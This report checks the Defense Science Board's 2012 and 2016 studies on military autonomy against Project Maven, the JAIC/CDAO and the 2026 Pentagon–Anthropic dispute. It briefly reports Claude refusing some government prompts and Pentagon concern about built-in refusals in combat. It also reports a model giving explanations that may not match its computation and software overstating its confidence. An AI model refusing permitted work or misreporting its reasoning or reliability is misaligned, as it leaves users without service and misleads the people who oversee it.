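# The Defense Science Board's 2012 and 2016 Reports on Military Autonomy, Checked Against What the Pentagon Did

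## What the two reports said and predicted

The Defense Science Board is a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its members are mostly scientists, engineers, company executives and retired officers, and the Pentagon is free to ignore their advice. The Board studied military autonomy, roughly the decisions that armed forces hand over to machines, in reports from 2012 and 2016. Both times it concluded that the Pentagon was adopting autonomy too slowly and that lack of trust was a main reason. This report checks those conclusions against three later Pentagon efforts: Project Maven, which applied machine analysis to drone video; the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) and its successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which govern and test military AI; and Replicator, a drive to buy cheap autonomous drones in large numbers.

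The first study began in March 2010. Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of Draper Laboratory chaired the task force, which stopped gathering information in October 2011 and produced the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). In November 2014 the Pentagon's head of acquisition asked for a second study. Ruth David, a private consultant, and Paul Nielsen, a retired Air Force major general at the Software Engineering Institute, chaired that one and stopped gathering information in August 2015. The resulting report, the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), is dated June 2016, but the trade publication C4ISRNET (2016) reported its release only in late August, when its evidence was a year old.

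Five members of the 2012 task force, including Murphy and Shields, also sat on the 2016 panel. Both panels included people from companies that sell to the Pentagon, such as Lockheed Martin. The second panel's agreement with the first is therefore weaker support for the advice than it might seem, though none of this makes the advice wrong.

### Two definitions

In the 2012 report, Murphy and Shields's task force defined autonomy broadly, as a capability that lets some action of a system run automatically or, within limits that programmers set, govern itself. This included anything that people delegate to the machine. The 2016 panel used a narrower definition. It called a system "automated" if it follows fixed rules with no room for deviation, and "autonomous" only if it develops and chooses among courses of action to reach a goal, using what it knows about the world, itself and the situation.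 The panel also distinguished autonomy "at rest", which is software that plans or advises, from autonomy "in motion", which acts in the physical world, as robots and self-driving vehicles do.

The two reports define autonomy differently. The 2012 report treats a drone that flies home when it loses its radio link as an example of autonomy, and of autonomy that was underused. Under the 2016 definition, the same drone is automated rather than autonomous if it is only following a fixed rule. The complaint that the Pentagon was slow to adopt autonomy therefore shifted somewhat between the two studies, from neglect of fairly simple functions to neglect of machines that make choices.

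Both reports held that full autonomy does not exist. The 2016 report said that no machine and no person is truly autonomous in the strict sense, and the 2012 report had made much the same point about soldiers and sailors.

### The 2012 diagnosis

The Defense Science Board's 2012 task force said that the armed services were not making full use of the autonomy already available to them. Automatic takeoff and landing, navigation between waypoints, route planning and automatic return to base were all proven, but the services used them on only some platforms. For example, two soldiers often operated a small drone together, one flying it and the other watching the raw video, although laptop software could plan the flight path and flag objects of interest. With that software, a single part-time operator could have handled several drones. For the much larger Predator, the task force suggested that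 automating takeoff and landing could cut operating costs by 30 percent.

The task force laid part of the blame on "levels of autonomy", scales that rank a system from complete human control to near independence. The scales come from early work for NASA by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who wanted a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were sharing the work at a given moment. The services had turned this vocabulary into a development plan, with each level as a milestone. But a drone may steer itself while sharing the sensor work with its operator and leaving weapons release entirely to a human, so no single level describes it. Developers who aimed for the next level also tended to build functions for the machine and neglect ways of showing the operator what the machine was doing.

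In *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, their briefing slides from June 2012, Murphy and Shields listed abandoning the levels of autonomy as their first recommendation. They proposed that designers instead ask whom in the chain of command a function serves, at which phase of the mission it helps, and what trade-offs it imposes on the rest of the system. They described five such trade-offs. One is between performance in expected conditions and resilience in unexpected ones, which the full report illustrates with drone patrols. Planners had expected to sustain about 20 patrols, but demand rose to 85 around the clock, and it became common for 170 people to support a single patrol.

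The finding about trust caught the attention of outsiders. Goldsmith (2012), in *Defense Science Board on Autonomous Systems*, passed on a summary by the journalist Spencer Ackerman, who called it "an unexpected conclusion" that distrust surrounded the robots the Pentagon already had. The co-chairs had named a "lack of trust among operators", who doubted that the machines would work as intended. They traced it largely to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the Pentagon had rushed systems to the front without enough training, support or settled ideas about how to use them, so troops often first learned to use them in combat.

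The task force never quite settled whether the distrust was a mistake. In places it treated the problem as a misunderstanding, saying that commanders pictured computers taking uncontrolled action when the software acts only within limits its designers chose. Yet it also found that many current designs were brittle, failing when conditions strayed from what the designers had expected, and it linked more autonomous platforms to friendly-fire deaths. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, highlighted that passage at the time in *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*. No unmanned, autonomous system had completed formal operational testing before it reached the field, which gave operators another decent reason to doubt these machines.

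The two explanations call for different remedies. Operators who misunderstand a reliable machine need training, but training them to trust a brittle one makes the problem worse. The task force asked for both training that builds trust and new testing methods, without saying which should come first.

### The 2016 "tipping point"

The second panel was more urgent. David and Nielsen wrote that autonomy, fueled by advances in AI, had reached a "tipping point" in value, and that the Pentagon must act at once to speed up its use. They argued that companies around the world were investing heavily in the underlying technology, anyone could buy the results, and an adversary that adopted them faster would gain the advantage. Decision speed also mattered, because a force whose machines decide quickly can act before its opponent has finished deciding.

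The co-chairs conceded that the tipping point was "difficult to quantify", and the Defense Science Board offered no measure of it. As evidence, the panel cited commercial successes such as Amazon's warehouse robots, self-driving mine vehicles and software that spots card fraud within 10 milliseconds. It also reported that the Pentagon had more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft, 40 percent of all its aircraft, but added that people remotely operated the vast majority of the department's robotic and unmanned vehicles.

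The panel gave three reasons why commercial success might not carry over. A company can rearrange a warehouse to suit the robot, while an army has to work with the terrain as it is. A company can leave the hard parts of a job to people, which may be impossible in contested territory. And companies, outside cybersecurity, rarely face an intelligent enemy who is trying to defeat the machine. These differences are large enough that the panel's judgment about a tipping point seems solid for commercial technology but much less so for war.

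The panel made 26 recommendations, including ten demonstration projects (one would put sensing software aboard drones), five longer-range research challenges (one on swarms), new approaches to testing and governance, work on countering enemy autonomy, and a plan for handling public objections. The co-chairs considered the institution-wide changes far more important and more urgent than any single program.

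### Trust and trustworthiness

The 2016 report devotes a chapter to trust and treats it more carefully than the 2012 report did. It distinguishes trustworthiness, which is how reliably a machine does what its designers built it to do in the conditions they built it for, from trust, which is an attitude people take toward the machine. The report considers the trust of commanders, designers, testers, lawmakers and the American public as well as the operator's.

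People who trust a system more than it deserves will use it where it fails, and people who trust it too little will leave a good system idle or waste effort second-guessing it. The goal is "calibration", or reliance that matches what the machine can do. This partly clears up the confusion in the 2012 report, since more trust is no longer treated as good in itself.

The Defense Science Board then listed what can undermine trust even in a carefully designed system:

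- The machine senses and reasons differently from its human teammates. A deep neural network, the panel noted, may reach its answer by a "strikingly different path".
- It may not know its own condition, or may fail to notice that it has left the conditions it was designed for. Ice on a wing is a simple case, and a faked GPS signal is a harder one.
- People may be unable to see what it is doing, predict what it will do next, step in to correct it, or reconstruct its reasoning afterward.
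- The human and the machine may be pursuing different goals. In some airliner accidents of the 1990s the crew was trying to land while the flight computer was trying to abort the landing.
- The interface may be too slow for the situation. Pointing and clicking with a mouse does not suit an emergency.
- A machine that learns will outgrow the tests that it once passed.

Several of the proposed remedies would treat the machine like a new member of a military unit. It would come with a record of its training and experience, like a soldier's, and would rehearse missions with the people it would work with. Testing would continue throughout its service life. Independent "red teams" would attack the design at every stage, as an enemy would.

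The panel ends the chapter by predicting that systems "will not be adopted except in extreme cases", such as missions that nothing else can perform, unless they are trusted to perform well and not to cause "high-regret, unintended consequences".

This forecast is hard to check because the panel did not say whose trust is necessary or what it meant by "extreme cases." Its list of candidates is so long that somebody's trust will always be missing, and many counterexamples could be explained away as extreme cases. In 2012 the Board had described forces that used unmanned systems heavily while operators distrusted them and before formal testing was complete. That does not refute the forecast, because those systems were mostly remote-controlled and a war may count as an extreme case, but it suggests that urgent demand can bring a technology into service before people trust it. The forecast would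 be wrong if the Pentagon widely adopted systems that choose their own actions, for ordinary missions, while the people responsible for them still lacked good grounds for confidence.

Steven Aftergood (2016), in *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"*, observed that the Board did not consider catastrophic failure modes in any depth. The trust chapter supports this criticism. It mentions friendly fire, collateral damage and enemy deception as possibilities, but it never follows a weapon through an actual failure, and the only accidents it discusses involve commercial aircraft. It says little about how bad a failure could be, or how one might spread through a fleet running the same software. The gap is strange because the panel considered fear of high-regret outcomes the main obstacle to adoption.

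The study also treated lethal weapons unevenly. Micah Zenko wrote in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*, published the day the study was released, that it made no specific recommendations about fully autonomous lethal systems for offensive use. Yet in one of its ten demonstration projects, the Navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would experiment with a minefield of "autonomous lethal" undersea vehicles.

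### What counts as being right

The Board's reports contain diagnoses, forecasts and recommendations, and each needs a different test. Diagnoses, such as the claim that operators distrusted their drones, describe conditions when the panels wrote, so they should be checked against evidence from that time. Forecasts should be checked against later events. Recommendations are neither true nor false, so they can only be judged by whether the Pentagon followed them and whether doing so helped.

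Even when the Pentagon did what the Board had advised, the advice may not have been the cause. In November 2012, four months after the date on the first report, the Pentagon issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. The timing suggests a connection, but the Pentagon was already fielding thousands of drones and had plenty of other reasons to write such a policy. The Board's influence is also uncertain after 2016, when commercial progress, foreign competition and other advisory panels were all encouraging the same changes.

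### The technology forecast

The Defense Science Board's 2016 panel made one broad technology forecast, a table that sorts capabilities into those available at the time, those likely in the near term and those that might arrive in the long term. A selection of its entries:

| | Available | Likely near term | Possible long term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Object recognition | Combining perception with motor skills | Scene understanding |
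| Think and decide | Rule-based decisions on specific tasks; learning from training data | Transparent decision logic; anomaly recognition | General purpose, idea-based reasoning; judgment and intuition |
| Act | Planning a route | Avoiding obstacles; dexterity | Moving through dense, changing surroundings |
| Team | Rule-based coordination of several platforms | Provably correct emergent behavior; natural language processing | Understanding intent |

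The panel gave no dates for its near-term and long-term items, so nobody can say whether a capability came early or late. But readers can still check the order, because the near-term items should have arrived before the long-term ones.

Reasoning and transparency arrived in the reverse of the predicted order. A single commercial language model can now draft a contract, debug a program and work through a physics problem, though it wasn't built specifically for any of these tasks. A system that can attempt all of them is doing general-purpose reasoning in any ordinary sense of the phrase, although the models still make mistakes and none of these tasks resembles planning an air campaign.

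Transparent decision logic has developed more slowly. The same models are neural networks with billions of numbers set by training, not by rules that someone wrote down. Researchers can trace parts of how a model reaches an answer but cannot give a complete account. A model can generate an explanation when asked, but that explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer. So a capability from the panel's long-term column is in commercial use, while transparent decision logic, from its near-term column, is still a research problem for the systems that do the reasoning.

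The panel may have had a different kind of machine in mind. It listed transparent logic in the near-term column next to "explicit and testable knowledge representation", which suggests systems that reason from facts and rules a person can read. Transparency is a modest goal for such systems, but general reasoning came from large neural networks instead. In January 2017 JASON, another panel of scientists that advises the government, wrote of the "broad and unforeseen successes" of these networks, as Secrecy News' *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success* (2017) reported. That only partly excuses the Board, because JASON dated the successes from 2010, well before the Board stopped gathering information, and the Board's own trust chapter had warned that neural networks reason in unfamiliar ways.

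The 2016 table appears to misplace "provably correct emergent behavior", a guarantee that many simple machines, each following its own rules, will together do what their designers intend. In 2012 the Defense Science Board's task force had listed this as a gap, writing that no tools existed to predict whether the right behavior would emerge, or what would happen if the environment changed radically. The 2016 table rates it "likely" in the near term and gives no reason for the change. A proof would have to cover every environment the group might meet, including one that an enemy has altered on purpose, which is difficult for machines that follow fixed rules and more difficult for machines that learn.

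It is harder to judge whether the panel was too cautious about scene understanding. Commercial models can now describe a photograph and answer questions about it, but the military problem is tougher. The 2012 task force gave the example of a ground vehicle that must tell a bush it can drive over from weeds that hide a rock or a drop into a creek bed. Success with photographs does not show that a vehicle can do this at speed, let alone against camouflage. The panel did put natural language processing in the correct column. In 2012 the task force knew of no unmanned vehicle that took spoken or written instructions in ordinary language, and conversation with software is now routine.

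The 2016 panel also repeated one forecast with dates. Citing the Boston Consulting Group, it wrote that cars able to drive themselves in limited circumstances, such as on the freeway in good weather, would begin to reach the market in 2016 and might be on the road in large numbers by 2017. Carmakers were selling systems by then that could steer and brake on a freeway, but the driver had to keep watching the road, so the forecast holds only if "drive themselves" includes cars that a driver must supervise.

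The panel believed that commanders' trust depended on systems being able to explain and justify their recommendations, and it expected that ability to arrive before general reasoning. General reasoning came first, and the most capable systems are among the hardest to explain. If the panel was right about trust, the Pentagon should have avoided using these systems except where nothing else would work. If the Pentagon used them more widely, either it found another basis for trust, such as long experience or testing, or adoption needed less trust than the panel believed.

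## Project Maven: machine analysis of drone video, and the opposition to it

Project Maven began in 2017 as a small Pentagon effort to use software to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. By 2026 it had more than 100,000 users and helped commanders find and strike targets. Maven relied on deep learning, and the 2016 panel had warned that deep neural networks reason in ways unfamiliar to people. Maven's spread is therefore an early test of the forecast that the Pentagon would not widely adopt such systems until people trusted them.

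### The 2016 proposal and the 2017 memo

The second of the ten demonstration projects in the 2016 study comes closest to Maven. New airborne cameras were collecting more high-resolution video than radio links could carry, and analysts on the ground still went through the footage by hand, though little of it showed anything of military interest. The Defense Science Board proposed using machine learning to screen the video on board the aircraft and transmit only the useful part. DARPA and Air Force researchers would adapt software the military already had, install it on an unmanned aircraft the size of a business jet, and use it to track surface-to-air missiles during Red Flag, a large air combat exercise.

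The panel wanted a better than 90 percent likelihood that the transmission would include information about a target. This differs from requiring the software to identify nine targets in ten correctly, because an aircraft that sends every doubtful frame will seldom miss a tank, even if its software confuses tanks with trucks. But the radio link prevents the aircraft from sending everything, and the panel specified a link no better than forces could expect in contested territory.

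Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created Maven in April 2017, ten months after the date on the Board's 2016 report. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he wrote that the Pentagon needed to "do much more, and move much faster" with AI. The team's first job was to label data and obtain software that would detect and classify objects in video from drones flying against the Islamic State, and alert analysts to them. Breaking Defense (2017) reported that the volume of video was overwhelming those analysts. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the project, considered it neither realistic nor feasible to add 1,000 more analysts, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

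| | Project #2 (2016) | Maven memo (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Radio links and analysts' time | Analysts' time |
| Where the software runs | On the aircraft | Not specified |
| Budget | $80 million over three years | None given |
| Timetable | Three years | 90-day sprints, monthly reports to Work |
| Required performance | Better than 90 percent likelihood of transmitting target information | None given |
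| Lead | DARPA, with Air Force researchers | Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence |

In his memo, Work cited "numerous studies" in support of the project but named none. The Board's may have been one, but the memo doesn't connect Maven to the Board's Project #2, and the two had different purposes. The Board wanted aircraft that could keep working when an enemy jammed their communications, while Work wanted to help analysts who could not keep up with the video from a campaign where the radio links mostly worked.

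Maven's first task was also narrower. Of the three levels of analysis the Board had described, Work asked only for the first, identifying objects. The other two were working out how the objects relate to one another and estimating what threat they pose, including the enemy's intent.

### From spotting objects to planning strikes

Maven moved much faster than the Board's three-year plan. In mid-2017 its chief, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, aimed to have algorithms in the war zone by the end of the year. They would look for 38 classes of objects, according to a Defense Department article. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that Maven's team, which started with six people, had put its software to use against the Islamic State, and that the military intelligence staff using it praised it highly.

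That reception differs from the distrust the Board had found among drone operators in 2012, probably in part because the software does a different job. A drone that misjudges its own flight path may crash, but if software wrongly labels a truck, an analyst who checks the footage can correct the error.

The later Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, not only labels video but also combines intelligence reports, sensor data and other feeds for commanders, and it speeds up the steps that lead to a strike. A five-year contract in 2024 was to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations for a region or function (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). In 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion.

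The war with Iran in 2026 brought a second jump in users. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). "Everybody wants this," he said. In March the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, had ordered officials to make it a program of record, with an established place in the Pentagon's plans and budget, by the end of September. The 2016 panel had worried about weak "operational pull", meaning demand from the forces that would use a technology, but the forces were asking for this software before it had that status.

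The panel also predicted that the first autonomous systems used in combat would probably help commanders and their staffs understand the situation and plan missions. This forecast describes the Maven Smart System fairly well.

The same study made a more ambitious proposal for air planning. In 2016, as many as 50 people took 12 hours to write the master plan for a day of large-scale air operations, which had to be finished 24 hours before the first aircraft flew. The Defense Science Board feared that a clever enemy would show one plan, wait until the Americans could no longer adapt, and switch to another. Forces had already found ways around the schedule. The panel cited an analysis from the 2003 Iraq war in which almost 80 percent of the targets aircraft struck had come up outside the formal process.

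The panel challenged an Air Force laboratory to produce a new plan within one hour of identifying targets. It suggested a budget of $25 million a year and a series of competitions, with the time limit falling from 12 hours to six and then to one. It added that better software would not be enough unless the Air Force also changed its staffing and the way its planners worked.

It is unclear whether Maven reached that goal. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the conference that Harper covered that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, which would be hard to sustain if 50 people had to write the plan by hand. But nobody can tell from the total how long the planning took, how many strikes the force would have managed without Maven, or how many hit the wrong thing. Staffs may have prepared many of the targets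 before the war.

The evidence is better on the panel's complaint that planners relied on separate models that did not work together. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reported Stanley's statement that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analyzing data. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, listed logistics, readiness and budgeting among Maven's newer uses. Stanley conceded to Harper's audience that the Pentagon was still not good at connecting supply chains to plans for a long war.

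### How accurate is it?

Published measurements of Maven's accuracy are scarce. The best-known figures come from Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, who reported in 2024 on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, one of the system's heaviest users. Soldiers there correctly identified a tank about 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent.

These figures leave out false alarms, so a program that labeled everything a tank would never miss one. Software can still be useful if it scores lower than people do. Suppose a drone fleet films 100 tanks and analysts have time to watch a fifth of the footage. If they identify 84 percent of the tanks they see, they will find about 17. Software that scans all the footage and identifies 60 percent will flag 60, and people can then check what it flagged. In snow the same software would flag fewer than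 30, and a commander who did not know about the drop might take a lack of alerts to mean that no tanks were there.

The 2012 task force called this kind of failure brittleness. In 2021, Patrick Tucker of Defense One reported another example, from an Air Force experiment outside Maven with target-recognition software that had learned to find a single missile from an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave the software images of several missiles from nearly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time, but its confidence was 90 percent, according to Major General Daniel Simpson. The operator of such a system needs more than a confidence score to know when to stop relying on it.

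Maven also appears to reduce the number of people needed for targeting. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a case study of the 18th Airborne Corps by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could match the output of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had employed more than 2,000. But the study compares an enthusiastic unit's performance in exercises with a real war two decades earlier. Networks, data storage and procedures had all changed in between, so Maven cannot account for the whole hundredfold reduction, though even a much smaller reduction would be large.

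The corps's approach resembled the 2016 panel's suggestion that people and machines rehearse missions as a team. Soldiers and software developers worked through repeated exercises together and changed the system as they found faults. Soldiers who have seen Maven miss tanks in the snow have good reason to double-check its results in those conditions.

Maven's speed makes it attractive, but it also leaves less time for the human review that makes its errors tolerable. Probasco reported that the corps wanted to be able to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. If 20 people split that work evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

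None of this suggests that troops distrust Maven too much. Demand has doubled in a year, which does not fit the 2012 report's picture of good software sitting idle. Over-trust is the likelier danger, but detecting it would require comparing how often people approve the software's mistakes with how often they reject its correct answers. Without those numbers, the growth in users is evidence that people rely on Maven, but not that they rely on it the right amount.

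### Google's employees

The 2016 panel expected objections from outside the armed forces as well. It noted that nearly all skepticism about military autonomy concerned lethal weapons, and warned that a backlash against non-lethal and semi-autonomous systems could grow.

In Recommendation 10, the Defense Science Board said every autonomous program should have a communications plan that explained, from the start of development, how the program was building in safety, security and audit trails. It also said officials should meet the public regularly to build confidence that the Pentagon was obeying treaties and its own policies. The board suggested learning from the Army's programs for destroying chemical weapons.

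Work's memo included no such plan. He sent a copy to the Pentagon's head of public affairs but gave that office no task. Shanahan and Cukor discussed Maven openly, but few people knew that Google was supplying some of the image-recognition technology until the news site Gizmodo reported it in March 2018.

Within weeks, more than 3,000 Google employees had signed a letter asking their chief executive to cancel the contract. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked for a policy against ever building warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. Robert Work argued that the software might save hundreds of lives, including those of American troops and civilians. In June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract, then published principles that ruled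 out work on weapons.

The panel had foreseen this fairly well. Employees protested even though Maven's software didn't fire weapons. Their fear that video labels could end up guiding strikes was also reasonable, given what the Maven Smart System now does.

The proposed remedy looks weaker. People who lived near the Army's chemical weapons plants were mostly afraid of a leak, which an agency can address by explaining its safety measures, but the Google employees objected to the purpose of the work. Explaining audit trails would not have persuaded someone who did not want to help the military find targets, though openness about Google's role might have spared both sides the anger caused by its late discovery.

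The protest did little to slow adoption. Other companies, including Palantir, took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build weapons.

### Anthropic and the limits on use

The 2026 dispute began with the management of a supplier, the AI company Anthropic. US defense and intelligence agencies had used its language model, Claude, since 2024. Late that year Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, announced that it would offer Claude to such agencies. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a detailed history of the dispute.

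Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job and that a mistake could have grave consequences. His main concern about surveillance was that AI makes possible things that existing law did not anticipate. The company also said that giving up the limits would betray its founding purpose.

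The Pentagon's first reason was about authority. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A commander would understandably not want to depend on such a call.

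Hegseth set a deadline of February 27. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to guard against sabotage by adversaries. In a memo supporting the decision, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". Lawfare described a related worry, that Anthropic had built undisclosed guardrails into its products.

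The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. Judge Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot view, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company, but Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing the government. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei "we are very close here" the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation.

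In September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law. The judges held, two to one, that the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Two of the judges had focused on the technology itself at a hearing in May, where Neomi Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

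The worry about built-in restrictions has some basis. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and a refusal in combat would matter more. But the Pentagon was using a separate version for national security work and could test it for refusals. Unpredictability is a poor reason to single out Anthropic, because it applies equally to its competitors' models.

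Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

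The 2016 panel counted designers among the people whose trust matters, but it generally assumed the Pentagon would need persuading to use a machine. In this case the Pentagon wanted fewer limits, and the designer said its product was not ready for one of the uses.

As the panel had feared, an argument over lethal weapons spread to non-lethal uses, though in a way the panel had not considered. The president, rather than the public, forced Claude out of government offices. The Treasury and the housing finance agency, which have nothing to do with weapons, stopped using it along with everyone else.

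A communications plan like the one in Recommendation 10 would have helped little here, because both sides knew what the safeguards were and disagreed about who should set them. Public discussion even became part of the case against Anthropic, as Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for calling it a risk.

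## The JAIC and the CDAO: who governs and tests military AI

In the Anthropic cases, federal judges had to decide whether the Pentagon could rely on software that nobody can fully inspect. The Pentagon's own managers and testers usually make that decision, and the Board had advice for both. The Pentagon organized its managers differently than the Board suggested. It gave its testers much of the guidance the Board wanted, then cut the staff of the office that wrote a central part of it.

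### A committee or a central office

The Defense Science Board's 2016 panel considered putting a central office in charge of military autonomy, like the one the Pentagon created to counter roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. Such an office has a large permanent staff, controls its own money and directs both development and fielding. The panel thought this was the surest way to move fast, and credited the approach with the quick arrival of cruise missiles and remotely piloted aircraft. But the office eventually has to hand its products to the Army, Navy or Air Force, and the panel wrote that this step "has proven difficult".

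The panel recommended an executive committee instead. Leaders of the services and defense agencies would meet to settle disputes over money, purchasing and policy, while the work stayed in the services. The Pentagon had managed stealth technology this way. The committee would find money for demonstrations and purchases, and make sure programs took an integrated approach to building trust.

The Pentagon still set up a central office, the JAIC, which opened in 2018 under Jack Shanahan, the general who had led Maven. In December 2021 the deputy secretary of defense ordered it merged with three offices that handled data, analytics and digital services. The combined office, the CDAO, began work by February 2022, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024). Its chief reported directly to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and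 AI Officer (CDAO)* says this arrangement was meant to produce an "empowered" office.

That arrangement lasted until August 2025, when the Pentagon moved the CDAO under its research and engineering chief. Some analysts warned that the move would weaken the office, but Andrew Mapes, its acting deputy, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it could now work much faster.

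The CDAO also changed its name in the fall of 2026, becoming the Super Intelligence Office because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Cameron Stanley still led it, with Mapes as his deputy. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that the office's website now lists only those two officials. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System. An anonymous source told Vincent that its director, Colonel Molly Solsbury, had left the post and that several other senior jobs were empty.

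### The handover problem

The difficulty the panel predicted has shown up most clearly in the Pentagon's rules for using AI safely, which it calls Responsible AI. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A 2022 plan then listed 64 lines of work to put them into practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the CDAO writes the guidance while the services and agencies carry it out.

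The two sides were supposed to work out problems in a council, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit. CDAO officials blamed other priorities. Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its share of the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn what other organizations were doing while it built its own oversight system. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter.

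The auditors also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. Four reported that none of their system's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten systems are a small sample of the 378 uses of AI the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, and a system can work well even if its requirements don't match the tenets. Still, a failed handover would look roughly like this, with detailed guidance at the center and patchy use of it elsewhere.

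Maven is harder to interpret. Nine years after it began, it is in the central office rather than in one of the services. That could mean no service was ready to take it over, but a system that commanders from every service share may simply belong in a central office.

An executive committee might not have done better, because the council that stopped meeting was also a kind of committee. However, its members were working-level officials, and the panel wanted people senior enough to redirect funding. The Pentagon ended up with a central office that depends on others to carry out its safety policy and a coordinating body too junior to compel them.

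### Finding the people

The panel had also warned that the Pentagon was losing the competition for technical talent. It recommended giving autonomy specialists career identifiers, so that the services could track them and keep assigning them to such work, and offering them top-tier special pay and retention bonuses. It also proposed that officials and company engineers swap jobs for months at a time, and that some reservists do their annual training at technology companies. The 2012 task force had made the same argument more briefly.

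The Pentagon has been slow to identify these specialists, which makes it hard to run a career track for them. GAO recommended that the CDAO set a timeline for fully defining and identifying the AI workforce. In August 2024 the Pentagon planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money. A year later, it had given GAO no further information.

The shortage also affected the staff responsible for trust in AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that the CDAO had filled only three of its ten authorized Responsible AI positions by February 2026.

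### The January 2026 strategy

Senior officials did pay close attention to AI in 2026, mainly to speed it up. On January 9 the Pentagon issued three memos on AI, data and innovation, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as a "wartime‑speed" agenda. The main memo is the Department of War's AI strategy (2026); the administration has used that name for the Defense Department since September 2025. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force.

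The strategy centers on seven "pace-setting projects". According to the Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*, they include AI-powered swarms, software agents that help manage battles, an effort to turn intelligence into weapons faster, and GenAI.mil, which gives personnel access to advanced generative models. The CDAO supports all seven. Beginning in July 2026, each project's leader must demonstrate progress monthly to the deputy secretary and the research chief, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

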